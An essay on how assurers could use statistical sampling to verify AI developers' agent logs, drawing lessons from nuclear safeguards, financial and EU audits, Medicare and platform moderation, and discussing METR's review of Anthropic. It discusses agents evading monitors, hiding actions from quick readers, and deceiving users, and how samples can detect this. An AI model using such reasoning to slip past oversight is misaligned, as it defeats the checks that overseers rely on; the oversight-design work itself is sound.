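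*Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) describes how election auditors can handle a list of ballots that may be wrong. If they draw a listed ballot that does not exist, or a number for which the list has no ballot, they substitute the ballot that would most weaken the evidence for the reported result. The paper proves that the true risk of confirming a wrong result then never exceeds the stated limit. The rule adds no work if the list is accurate and the auditors have a tight upper bound on the number of ballots.

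An assurer could apply this rule to sessions missing from the log. If outside records suggest up to 20.1 million sessions took place, the assurer can draw numbers from 1 to 20.1 million and count every number without a logged session as a deviation. A sample of 300 would include one or two such numbers on average.

### Sampling in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors plan their samples on the assumption that the inspected party may cheat, and may do so intelligently. A 1982 safeguards manual from the IAEA (1982) assumes that someone who wanted to divert a given amount of material would falsify as few items as possible, because each one adds to the risk of discovery. The sample size follows from that number:

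n = N × (1 - β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β is the acceptable probability of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items the cheater would have to falsify. To find D, inspectors divide the amount they want to be able to detect by the average amount in an item.

If inspectors check n of N items, the chance that they don't select a given falsified item is 1 - n/N, and the chance that they select none of the D falsified items is about (1 - n/N)^D. Setting the second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. This slightly overstates the sample size needed, but Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the excess is never more than three items in cases relevant to safeguards.

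In one of the manual's examples, a plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kilograms of uranium each, and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms. A cheater would have to empty 75 items to take that much, so the inspectors check 470. In another example, a plant holds 360 items with 0.375 kilograms of plutonium each, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 8 kilograms. A cheater would have to empty only 22 items, so the inspectors check 48, a much larger share of the total.

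For 1,000 altered sessions among 20 million, the formula gives these samples:

| Chance of selecting at least one altered session | Sessions to read |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4,500 |
| 50% | 13,900 |
| 90% | 46,000 |
| 95% | 59,800 |

The first three rows use the IAEA's common levels of verification, which it calls low, medium and high. A 50 percent chance is far too low to support a clean conclusion on one quarter's log, but it may still deter cheating, which is one purpose of safeguards. If the assurer drew a new sample each quarter, a developer that altered 1,000 sessions in each of four quarters would have a 94 percent chance of having at least one selected.

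The formula is most useful when the assurer can say how much cheating would matter. Suppose the assurer wants to detect 600,000 hidden research hours among the fictional developer's 8,000 large jobs, which average 2,500 hours each. If the jobs were all about that size, the developer would have to falsify about 240 of them, and a sample of 100 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But if a few jobs are far larger than the rest, the developer could hide the same hours in a handful of them, so the assurer should again check all of the largest jobs and apply the formula to the others in groups of similar size.

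Spreading falsification over several groups does not improve a cheater's chance of escaping detection, because the IAEA manual sizes each group's sample as if all the diverted material might be there. If a cheater takes half the amount from each of two groups, the chance of escaping selection is about 22 percent in each group and about 5 percent in both together. This result depends on counting a single falsified item in any group as detection. That rule is stricter than the tests of agent records that allow a few deviations, and it suits deliberate alteration because one proven case is enough to open an investigation.

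Inspectors also have to consider what each instrument can detect. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) compares three instruments for checking used reactor fuel, which comes in assemblies of many thin rods. The fastest takes an experienced inspector 3 seconds per assembly but detects a falsification only if every rod is missing. The second takes a minute and detects a falsification if at least 30 percent of the rods are missing. The slowest takes 7 minutes and can detect a single missing rod.

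In one example, a pond holds 2,500 assemblies of 96 rods each. A cheater could get enough plutonium to cause concern by emptying 4 assemblies, or by taking 28 rods from each of 14, too few for either of the two faster instruments to detect. For a 90 percent chance of detection whatever the cheater does, inspectors would need to check 172 assemblies with the fastest instrument, 543 with the second fastest and 379 with the slowest. The measurements would take about 53 hours.

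An assurer can combine three methods. Software could compare every session with its fingerprint, examiners could compare a sample of sessions with scheduler and repository records, and experts could read a smaller number in full. The experts have to read enough sessions to catch the subtlest alteration that matters, because a developer that knew the methods would choose an alteration that the other two checks could not detect.

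Safeguards inspectors also learned that careful checks of declared material can miss what was never declared. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to a 1997 model agreement with wider rights of access. Inspectors can now, for example, swipe surfaces and analyse the samples for traces of undeclared work. They sometimes inspect several sites at once, so that a country cannot move the same material between them and have it counted twice.

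For AI developers, undeclared sites would mean chips that the assurer does not know about. Jobs run on those chips would appear in neither the log nor the scheduler. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) discusses inspections that take a random sample of the chip identifiers reported at a site and check that each sampled chip is there. This could reveal that someone had moved chips elsewhere, but not that the developer had chips it never declared, so the assurer would also need sales records from the chipmaker.

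## How has sampling worked on other large sets of records?

Accounting firms, public auditors and health agencies have sampled large sets of records for decades. Their samples are often smaller than outsiders might guess, and most disputes about the results have been over what counts as an error.

### Financial audits

For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015), Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed the sampling experts at six international accounting firms, including the four largest. When these firms set the sample size for testing a control, they nearly always assume they will find no deviations. Most use a confidence level of 90 to 95 percent and a tolerable deviation rate of 5 to 10 percent, which leads to samples of 22 to 59 items.

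A sample of 22 with no failures gives an upper limit of 9.9 percent on the failure rate, at 90 percent confidence. At that limit, almost 800 of the fictional developer's 8,000 large computing jobs would lack approval. Company auditors can accept this because they also test the amounts directly.

Confidence levels vary far more in tests of amounts, from 30 to 96 percent. One firm accepts 30 percent when the risks are low and its other tests are effective, but requires 95 percent when the risks are significant, the controls are weak and the other tests are ineffective. With a tolerable misstatement of 5 percent of the total and no expected errors, a sample needs 8 items in the first case and 60 in the second. Most samples contain between 10 and 100 items.

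For tests of amounts, four of the six firms emphasise statistical methods, usually monetary-unit sampling. For tests of controls, the six are evenly split between statistical and nonstatistical methods. Five let auditors pick control items haphazardly, meaning without random numbers or a deliberate pattern, and only one of the five requires a larger sample when they do. Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that auditors may struggle to pick unbiased samples this way. Someone picking sessions from an agent log by hand would probably choose too many long or strange ones, whereas a computer can draw random numbers in seconds.

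Two firms allow an auditor who finds a deviation to double the sample and pass the control if no more turn up. With a sample of 22 items, a control with a true deviation rate of 10 percent has a 9.8 percent chance of passing on the first sample. Allowing a second 22 items after a single deviation raises that chance to 12.2 percent, above the 10 percent risk the plan was meant to allow. An expert at another firm said its auditors typically don't extend the sample, because they would probably keep finding deviations.

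The firms' experts said auditors have the most trouble deciding what to do about the errors they find. All six firms generally require auditors to project errors onto the whole population, but some teams skip this when the error in the sample looks small. One expert said most auditors cannot recalculate the projection by hand.

The firms also disagree about "anomalies", errors that an auditor treats as one-offs and leaves out of the projection. One firm forbids this, while another lets teams do it without consulting anyone. In the earlier sample of 60 computing jobs, treating job B's double-counted hours as a one-off would cut the estimated overstatement from 140,000 hours to 85,000, so a developer would have a reason to argue for it. The assurer should therefore agree in advance to project every error unless someone has traced its cause and counted all the other cases.

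The PCAOB inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies, and its inspectors had already reported the trouble with sample errors in 2008. It later criticised how firms sampled revenue. Some firms responded by testing more individual sales, and one now requires at least 25 items when it tests revenue in audits that the PCAOB can inspect. An assurer of agent logs would probably have no such inspector, at least at first, so publishing the sampling plan and results in enough detail for others to check would help.

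### European Union spending

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, estimates each year how much of the EU budget was paid in error. It uses monetary-unit sampling and treats an error rate above 2 percent as material. Its *2024 EU audit in brief* defines an error as money paid when the conditions for payment were not met, whether the fault lay with the recipient, a national administration or the European Commission, which manages the budget.

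For 2024, the Court estimated an error rate of 3.6 percent on €167.9 billion of spending, or about €6 billion. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.6 to 4.6 percent, entirely above the threshold. The Court issued an adverse opinion, meaning it found material errors across much of the spending.

*The devil in the details* (Apelblat, 2026) reports that the latest rate is 3.8 percent, on €130.8 billion of spending in 2025. The adverse opinion for that year is the seventh in a row. The margins of error are about a percentage point, so the rise from 3.6 percent in 2024 could easily be chance. The fall from 5.6 percent in 2023 is harder to attribute to chance, because the intervals for 2023 and 2024 barely overlap.

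The Court also publishes results for each main area of spending, but these are less precise. It examined 228 transactions in agriculture and the environment and estimated a 2024 error rate of 2.6 percent, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.3 percent. It classed the area as materially affected by error even though the true rate could have been below 2 percent. A developer given this verdict could fairly object that the sample had not proved it. An assurer can avoid this dispute by stating beforehand whether the estimate or one end of the interval will decide the result.

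The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* sets minimum sample sizes according to how likely errors are and how well the controls work:

| Risk of error before controls | Court's view of the controls | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|
| Not high | Excellent | 30 |
| Not high | Good | 55 |
| Not high | Poor or untested | 125 |
| High | Excellent | 55 |
| High | Good | 80 |
| High | Poor or untested | 150 |

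A first examination of an agent log would fall in the last row. The model adds 20 percent to the sample when auditors select in two stages. That increase would be much too small for actions drawn from agent sessions. In the earlier example, which took 20 actions from each session, the sample had to be 6.7 times as large.

### A dispute over the EU error rate

The European Commission makes its own estimates of the error rate, and they are much lower than the Court's:

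| Spending area, 2024 | Court's estimate | Commission's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single market, innovation and digital | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Cohesion, resilience and values | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Neighbourhood and the world | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The Brussels Times' *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other about annual audit* reports that the Commission distrusts a figure projected from around 800 transactions and prefers its own, which draws on "hundreds of thousands of controls" by EU and national bodies. The Commission also says that in most cases the errors are later corrected and the money recovered. The Court's president, Tony Murphy, replied that the two institutions are looking at different things and that the Commission was "overcooking" the disagreement.

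The number of controls is a weak argument, because many checks can all miss the same errors. Results from cohesion spending, which supports poorer regions, suggest that this happens. National audit authorities had reported 47 errors in the 223 transactions that the European Court of Auditors sampled. The Court found another 44 that they had missed or not fully corrected, so the authorities had dealt properly with about half of the errors at best. They had also reported remaining error rates of 2 percent or less for 29 of 30 sets of accounts, but the Court's work showed that the true rate was above 2 percent for 16 of the 30.

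A developer may cite thousands of internal reviews of its agents' work. The assurer should re-examine a random sample of the sessions that those reviewers passed, because the number of reviews is little evidence of their quality.

Misplaced trust can also make samples too small. An EU text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, expects national authorities to sample at a confidence level of at least 60 percent where they consider a spending system highly reliable, and at least 90 percent where they consider its reliability low. A lower confidence level allows a smaller sample, so an authority that wrongly rates a system as reliable will check too few records.

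The other part of the dispute concerns what an error means. Brian Gray, a former head of internal audit at the Commission, told The Brussels Times that grants come with so many conditions that even a well-intentioned recipient can easily break one. Under the Court's definition, a payment to a recipient who breaks a condition is an error, even if the money was used for its intended purpose, such as building a road.

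However, the Court does not include every breach in its estimate. In cohesion spending, it found breaches of public procurement rules in 15 procedures but counted only three, because the other 12 had no direct effect on the payment. An assurer of agent logs needs a similar rule for deciding when to count breaches such as missing approvals.

Changing the conditions can also change the error rate, even if the work does not improve. The EU's pandemic recovery fund pays governments for reaching agreed milestones and targets, regardless of actual costs. In 2024, the Court examined 395 of these and found that 12 did not meet the conditions. It warns against comparing this result with the ordinary budget, where breaches of cost and procurement rules cause many of the errors. Similarly, a developer's labelling errors would fall if it loosened its definition of AI research so that either label was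 correct for doubtful sessions.

The Court's clean opinion on EU revenue does not cover revenue that nobody reported, such as customs duties lost to the illicit economy. Missing sessions leave a similar gap in an audit of agent logs.

Cipriani (2021), a former director at the European Court of Auditors, writes in *Improving the Accountability of the EU Budget's Multilevel Implementation* that the annual opinion takes at least 40 percent of the Court's audit capacity and provides only limited assurance. The sample has only around 800 transactions, so most of the work presumably lies in examining each one properly. The same would be true of reading agent sessions.

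### Medicare claims

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Each year the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) checks a stratified random sample of the claims that doctors, hospitals and suppliers submit to traditional Medicare. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* gives an improper payment rate of 6.55 percent for the 2025 fiscal year, or $28.83 billion. That implies total payments of about $440 billion.

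CMS's sample is far larger than the EU's. It used to contain 50,000 claims a year, but CMS cut it to 37,500 starting with the 2025 report, according to AAPC, an association of medical coders. If nothing else changed, the cut would widen the margin of error by about 15 percent. The sample may be so large partly because CMS also reports on the individual contractors that process the claims, and each of those reports needs enough claims of its own.

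The process is close to what an assurer would do with an agent log. A statistical contractor draws the sample from a central database and makes sure each claim appears in the database only once, as CMS (2026) requires. Reviewers then ask for the medical records. Nurses, doctors and certified coders read the records and judge whether the payment followed Medicare's rules (CMS, *Introduction to Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Program*).

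CMS counts a claim as an error if no records arrive within 75 days, a limit it has shortened to 60 days starting with the 2026 report. Reviewers still examine late records that arrive before the reporting period closes, so a slow hospital can clear its claim. An assurer who counts missing sessions as deviations could likewise accept late evidence until the report is final, though that evidence would need extra scrutiny.

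Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B* reports that improper payments include underpayments and payments with insufficient information as well as overpayments. People often misread the Medicare rate as a measure of fraud. A genuine operation counts as an error if its paperwork is lost, and reviewers may pass a claim supported by skilful forgeries.

The error sample for Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, is misread in the opposite way. Paragon Health Institute's *Why CMS Improper Payment Rate Can't Be Trusted* (2026) criticises some states for citing a low rate as evidence that they have little fraud or waste. The think tank argues that the sample was never designed to measure fraud and leaves out most waste and abuse. The first of these points applies equally to agents. A low rate of wrong labels would be no evidence that agents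 rarely deceive their users, because the readers who checked the labels were not looking for deception.

Medicare's rate has met a 10 percent compliance threshold for nine years, but at 6.55 percent it is more than three times the EU's limit. Statistical methods can't determine which threshold is right, so an assurer has to justify the tolerable rate by how people will use the figure.

Medicare's figures also arrive late. CMS publishes the sampled claims in a dataset, *Medicare Fee-for-Service Comprehensive Error Rate Testing*. Each annual report covers claims submitted in the 12 months ending the previous June, so the 2025 rate describes claims from July 2023 to June 2024. This delay is tolerable for a programme that changes slowly, but AI developers change so fast that an equally late report on their agents would describe practices the company no longer followed.

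The dataset is a good model for publishing audit results. It lists the type of claim, the reviewers' decision and an error code for each sampled claim, so outsiders can look for patterns. A developer could probably publish similar data for sampled sessions, giving its own label, the assurer's label and the reason for any difference, while keeping the transcripts secret.

### Decisions by online platforms

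The moderation records of online platforms are the closest parallel to agent logs. Software makes a large share of the moderation decisions, there are billions of records, and people disagree about whether a given post breaks the rules.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes quarterly figures on how it enforces its rules. One of them, prevalence, estimates how often users see content that breaks the rules, based on reviewers' judgments of a sample of content views. The accounting firm EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had calculated them according to its stated criteria in all material respects, and that its controls over them worked. Meta published the result in May 2022.

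That conclusion is about the calculation and the controls. It would hold even if Meta's reviewers regularly missed hate speech written in slang, which would make the reported prevalence too low. To find such a mistake, an auditor would have to give a sample of the same posts to independent reviewers who know the slang.

Meta also reports a "proactive rate", the share of the rule-breaking content it acted on that it found before any user complained. The rate excludes rule-breaking posts that Meta missed, so it could be 95 percent whether Meta missed ten posts or ten thousand. To estimate how many it missed, an auditor could not just check the calculation but would have to sample posts that Meta left alone, as an assurer has to sample the actions that an agent monitor let through.

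The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. For each duty under the Act, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and must explain why if it could not examine something. The Commission's rules for these audits require "reasonable assurance", the level that financial auditors give. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

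Many of the duties concern procedures. For example, a platform must tell users why it removed their posts. An auditor can check a sample of removals to see whether each user received an explanation, but a platform could pass this check even if every removal was wrong. The Act also requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. These indicators concern the decisions themselves, so testing them directly requires people to judge a sample of posts again, including posts that the software left up.

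Platforms must also send their reasons for each moderation decision to a public database run by the Commission. Outsiders can sample from this enormous list, but the entries do not include the posts, and a harmful post that the platform never noticed has no entry. A list of agent sessions with labels but no transcripts would have the same limits.

### What carries over to agent logs

The large volume of records should cause few problems. The Court of Auditors estimates the error in more than €100 billion of spending from about 800 transactions, and Medicare's much larger sample is still a tiny part of its claims. Machine records are also easier to sample because software can remove duplicates and draw a random sample from a complete list, as CMS does with Medicare claims. The methods also work when people dispute the labels, as long as the auditor publishes a definition and applies it consistently.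 The Commission has disputed the Court's estimates for years, but anyone can see which payments the Court counts as errors and why.

Medicare reviewers apply written rules on coverage, coding and billing, and the Court can consult the regulation behind each grant. Auditors of agent logs have no comparable rulebook for deciding when a session counts as AI research or when an agent leads a task. The first few audits would probably reveal many cases that the people who wrote the criteria did not foresee.

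They also lack a history of errors. Accounting firms can plan their samples expecting no deviations because they usually know the client or the type of control. The Court uses its earlier results to decide which spending is low-risk, such as staff salaries and pensions, and to estimate how widely the errors will vary. An assurer who copied the firms' samples of 22 to 59 items would be relying on experience that nobody yet has with agents. A pilot sample could start a record of errors, but that record would help only as long as the work and the labelling system stayed roughly the same, and a developer may replace its models several times a year.

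## What would a full sampling engagement look like?

An assurer could test the main figures in the invented log by examining 5,090 items, which would take about 1,130 hours. That is close to the time METR spent at Anthropic this autumn, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. The 1,130 hours cover only reading the items, and planning, agreeing on definitions and writing the report would take more time.

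### The order of work

The assurer and the developer first agree in writing on what counts as AI research and what counts as a missed case. They also agree on how large an error the assurer will tolerate in each figure and when the assurer will stop sampling. The agreement should cover clerical questions too, such as how to count a blank. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative.

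The assurer then tests the sampling frame by comparing the log's total hours with the scheduler's and tracing 1,000 random jobs from the scheduler into the log. If the log contains all 1,000, at most 0.3 percent of the scheduler's 2 million jobs, or about 6,000, are missing. This test must come before the other draws so that any sessions the developer restores to the log have the same chance of selection as the rest. After repairing the log, the developer fingerprints it again, and a new public seed determines the other four samples.

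Gaps in the frame also make those samples larger. The PCAOB says the tolerable misstatement for the sampled part of a total should ordinarily be smaller than for the whole, to leave room for errors in the unsampled part. If, for example, the scheduler shows 100,000 hours that the developer cannot restore to the log, the assurer should assume they were research. That leaves 500,000 of the 600,000 tolerable hours for research hidden under other labels, so the sample of other hours grows from 140 items to 168.

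The PCAOB allows one sample to serve two tests if it is large enough for the more demanding test and the auditor evaluates the two results separately. While examining the jobs behind the 150 research hours, the assurer could also note whether an employee had approved each job. But large jobs are more likely to be selected in this sample, so it would estimate the share of computing that had approval, which could be very different from the share of jobs that had it.

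After the reading, the assurer evaluates each sample and then checks whether the results fit together. In the earlier classification example, 3 percent of the sessions outside research turned out to be research. If those sessions used as much computing as the others, they would account for 840,000 hours, and a sample of 140 hours would have a 1.4 percent chance of containing none of them. Finding none would therefore suggest that the mislabelled sessions were small. If the hours sample contained several research jobs, the PCAOB's rules would have the auditor revise the risk assessments and reconsider the other tests that relied on them.

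### Planning an extension

The test fails if even one of the 140 other hours sampled turns out to be research. If the developer had hidden 140,000 research hours, well within the tolerable amount, the test would fail about half the time. An assurer who expects a few stray jobs should include an option to extend the sample in the plan before drawing it.

For example, the assurer could read 171 random hours and accept the result if none was research. If exactly one was, the assurer would read 60 more and accept only if none of those was research. If two or more of the first 171 were research, the developer would fail without further reading. This plan keeps the risk of accepting 600,000 hidden hours just under 5 percent, and it fails the developer with 140,000 hidden hours about 31 percent of the time. It takes between 16 and 46 more hours of reading than the basic plan.

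### What the reading costs

The table assumes 30 minutes for each item in the first three samples, 5 minutes for a trace and 10 minutes for an unflagged session.

| Sample | What it tests | Items | Hours | Hours at half the tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research hours | Whether the research total is too high | 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Other hours | Whether the research total is too low | 140 | 70 | 140 |
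| Sessions, 400 from each label | The share of sessions that are research | 800 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Jobs in the scheduler | Whether jobs are missing from the log | 1,000 | 83 | 167 |
| Unflagged sessions | How many cases the monitor missed | 3,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 5,090 | 1,128 | 3,057 |

Halving the tolerable error almost triples the hours of work, mostly because of the classification checks. These need four times as many items, because a margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The other four samples need twice as many items. An assurer who kept the 1.3-point margin for classification and halved the tolerable error for the other four samples would need about 1,860 hours.

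The 400 hours for classification cover only one reader per session. A second reader and an adjudicator would add about 416 hours, and I expect any contested label to need both.

The shakiest assumption is that an unflagged session takes 10 minutes to read. The reader is looking for one kind of event and does not have to work out what the session was for, but a careful agent could hide a lot from someone reading that fast. At 30 minutes per unflagged session, the whole plan would take about 2,130 hours. The assurer can test whether 10 minutes is enough by mixing in 100 sessions already known to contain a case. If readers overlooked some of them, the assurer would have to raise the limit on missed cases. Even the higher limit may be too low, because a monitor probably caught the known cases, which are therefore likely to be easier to spot.

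### How much risk the sample has to carry

The plan gives each test a 5 percent risk of accepting a bad figure. The audit risk model introduced earlier, rearranged, gives the risk that a later engagement could accept (TD):

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

AR, the overall risk of missing a material error, stays at 5 percent. A fair starting point for IR, the risk that such an error arises, is 100 percent, because software labels 20 million sessions under a disputed definition.

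The PCAOB's example sets CR, the control risk, at 50 percent, which means the controls would catch an error of this size only about half the time.

AP, the risk that the assurer's other tests miss the error, can differ between figures in the same log. If the developer owns 20,000 chips, they can supply at most 43.2 million accelerator-hours in a 90-day quarter, so a reported total of 50 million would be impossible. The assurer can't use this comparison to check how much of the computing went to research, so AP for that figure stays near 100 percent.

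The last column below gives the number of clean items needed for a tolerable error of 5 percent:

| Risk that controls miss the error (CR) | Risk that other tests miss it (AP) | Risk the sample may carry (TD) | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 32 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 45 |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 59 |

If the controls would miss only 10 percent of such errors and the other tests would miss 30 percent, the combined risk is already 3 percent. The PCAOB says the sample may not be necessary in that case, but agent logs are unlikely to qualify for this exception soon.

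The risk model is easy to abuse. AP is the risk that the other tests miss an error *given that the controls have already missed it*. Suppose the developer's control is an AI model that rechecks the labels, and the assurer's other test uses a similar model to do the same. The second model may miss almost everything the first one missed, even if it would catch 70 percent of errors on its own. AP is then close to 100 percent, and the sample can be allowed only a 10 percent risk of missing the error, instead of 33 percent.

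The model also assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible. When 5 percent of the population is wrong, readers who recognise only 80 percent of the wrong items have an 8.6 percent chance of finding none in a sample of 60. The chance is 4.6 percent if they recognise every wrong item.

### Confidence and assurance

A sample's confidence level is 100 percent minus TD, while the assurer's overall assurance is 100 percent minus AR. In the first row of the table, the sample's confidence level is only 67 percent, but overall assurance is still 95 percent because the controls and the other tests supply the rest. In the last row, the two are equal. The probability that the developer's figure is right also depends on how likely the figure was to be wrong before testing, so neither percentage is that probability.

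If an assurer signs a report with four conclusions, each with a 5 percent risk of error, the risk that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20 percent. Keeping the risk for the whole report to 5 percent would make the clean samples nearly 50 percent larger.

Accountants usually offer one of two levels of assurance, neither of which is defined by a fixed percentage. Under reasonable assurance, the assurer does enough work to state an opinion that the figure is correct in all material respects. Under limited assurance, the assurer does less work and reports only that it found nothing to suggest the figure was wrong. For the invented log, a limited engagement might consist of comparing totals, interviewing staff and reading 22 sessions. If 5 percent of the labels were wrong, those 22 sessions would contain no errors about a third of the time. Readers of a limited assurance report may not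 realise how little of the log was checked.

The full plan could support reasonable assurance on the research total and the classification if the developer provided everything the tests required. For rare events, the assurer should state the upper limit itself, because readers couldn't tell how high it is from a phrase such as "reasonable assurance".

### What the assurer could sign

For the total, if both samples of hours pass:

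> In our opinion, the developer's logged total of 12 million accelerator-hours for AI research is correct to within 600,000 hours under the developer's published criteria. Our samples had at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a larger error.

For the classification, using the earlier results:

> We estimate that 30.6 percent of logged sessions were AI research under the developer's published criteria, with a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. This is consistent with the reported 30 percent. Our two readers agreed on 96 percent of sessions before adjudication.

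For the rare event, if the 3,000 sessions contain no cases:

> We found no monitor evasion in 3,000 random sessions that the monitor had not flagged. Assuming that our readers recognised every case, we are 95 percent confident that evasion occurred in no more than about 20,000 of the 19.98 million unflagged sessions.

An assurer cannot conclude from 3,000 clean sessions that a monitor works, so the third sentence will disappoint a developer that hoped for that conclusion.

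Reporting a number matters most when it is close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

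### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the closest precedent so far for an outside engagement of this size. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also used employee surveys, and that its access to internal systems and unreleased models had some restrictions. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

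METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

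None of this appears to have been random sampling. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Lorica mentions a random draw of sessions, tasks or jobs, and the confidence interval is for a trend in benchmark scores. That suits METR's question, since no sample of sessions could show how fast models are improving. But the assessment therefore did not test Anthropic's 26 percent figure in the way described here, and it did not include the abandoned check of how Anthropic divides its computing.

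The redactions limit what outsiders can do with the result. METR had the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up its competitors. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

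Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence, because most company claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify. This objection is strong for a claim such as "our models are safe", but much weaker for "our agents used 12 million accelerator-hours on research". She also points out that published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators. That is a good reason to publish the sampling results, which would reveal far less to competitors than the evidence Anthropic redacted.

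### Who may read the transcripts

Ordinary auditors could do the 1,000 traces without opening a transcript, because the traces require only job numbers, times and chip counts. The classification checks are harder to staff because they require people who understand AI research. Many of those people have worked for a competitor or might want to work for the developer. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

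Anthropic has begun to give outsiders much of the access such an engagement would need. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who can report their conclusions.

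Anthropic's terms for outside review have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October under an older agreement, was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Under the new arrangement, six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

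Employee-like access may not be enough for sampling, because an assurer needs to be able to select any session in the log and employees often cannot open other teams' work. The METR staff also use Anthropic's hardware and offices. This keeps transcripts inside the company, but a developer that controls the readers' computers might be able to see which sessions they open and what they write about them. The assurer should at least keep its notes and draft conclusions on its own machines.

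Moving the transcripts to the assurer would create a different risk, which is that attackers could steal them from the assurer. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An assurer holding thousands of transcripts from a leading developer would be a more attractive target.

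Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could summarise or analyse material for the auditors when it is too sensitive for any outsider to read. That may be better than refusing access, but the assurer would be relying on the model's output and should say so in the report.

### Levels of assurance for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. They call the first level the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. The second, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation.

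These levels are separate from a sample's statistical confidence. An assurer could estimate an error rate very precisely by reading 100,000 sessions, but the estimate would be worthless if the developer had fabricated the log. The plan for the example log would probably fit within a second-level audit, since the assurer checks the developer's log against the scheduler and draws the samples independently. It could not meet the fourth level, which requires the assurer to be able to rule out material deception, because the developer also runs the scheduler.

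Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and want those conclusions to lapse when the assumptions stop being true. For the invented log, the opinion on classification could lapse when the developer replaces its labelling software or changes its definition of research. The opinion on last quarter's total would still stand, but estimating the next quarter's error rate would require a new sample.
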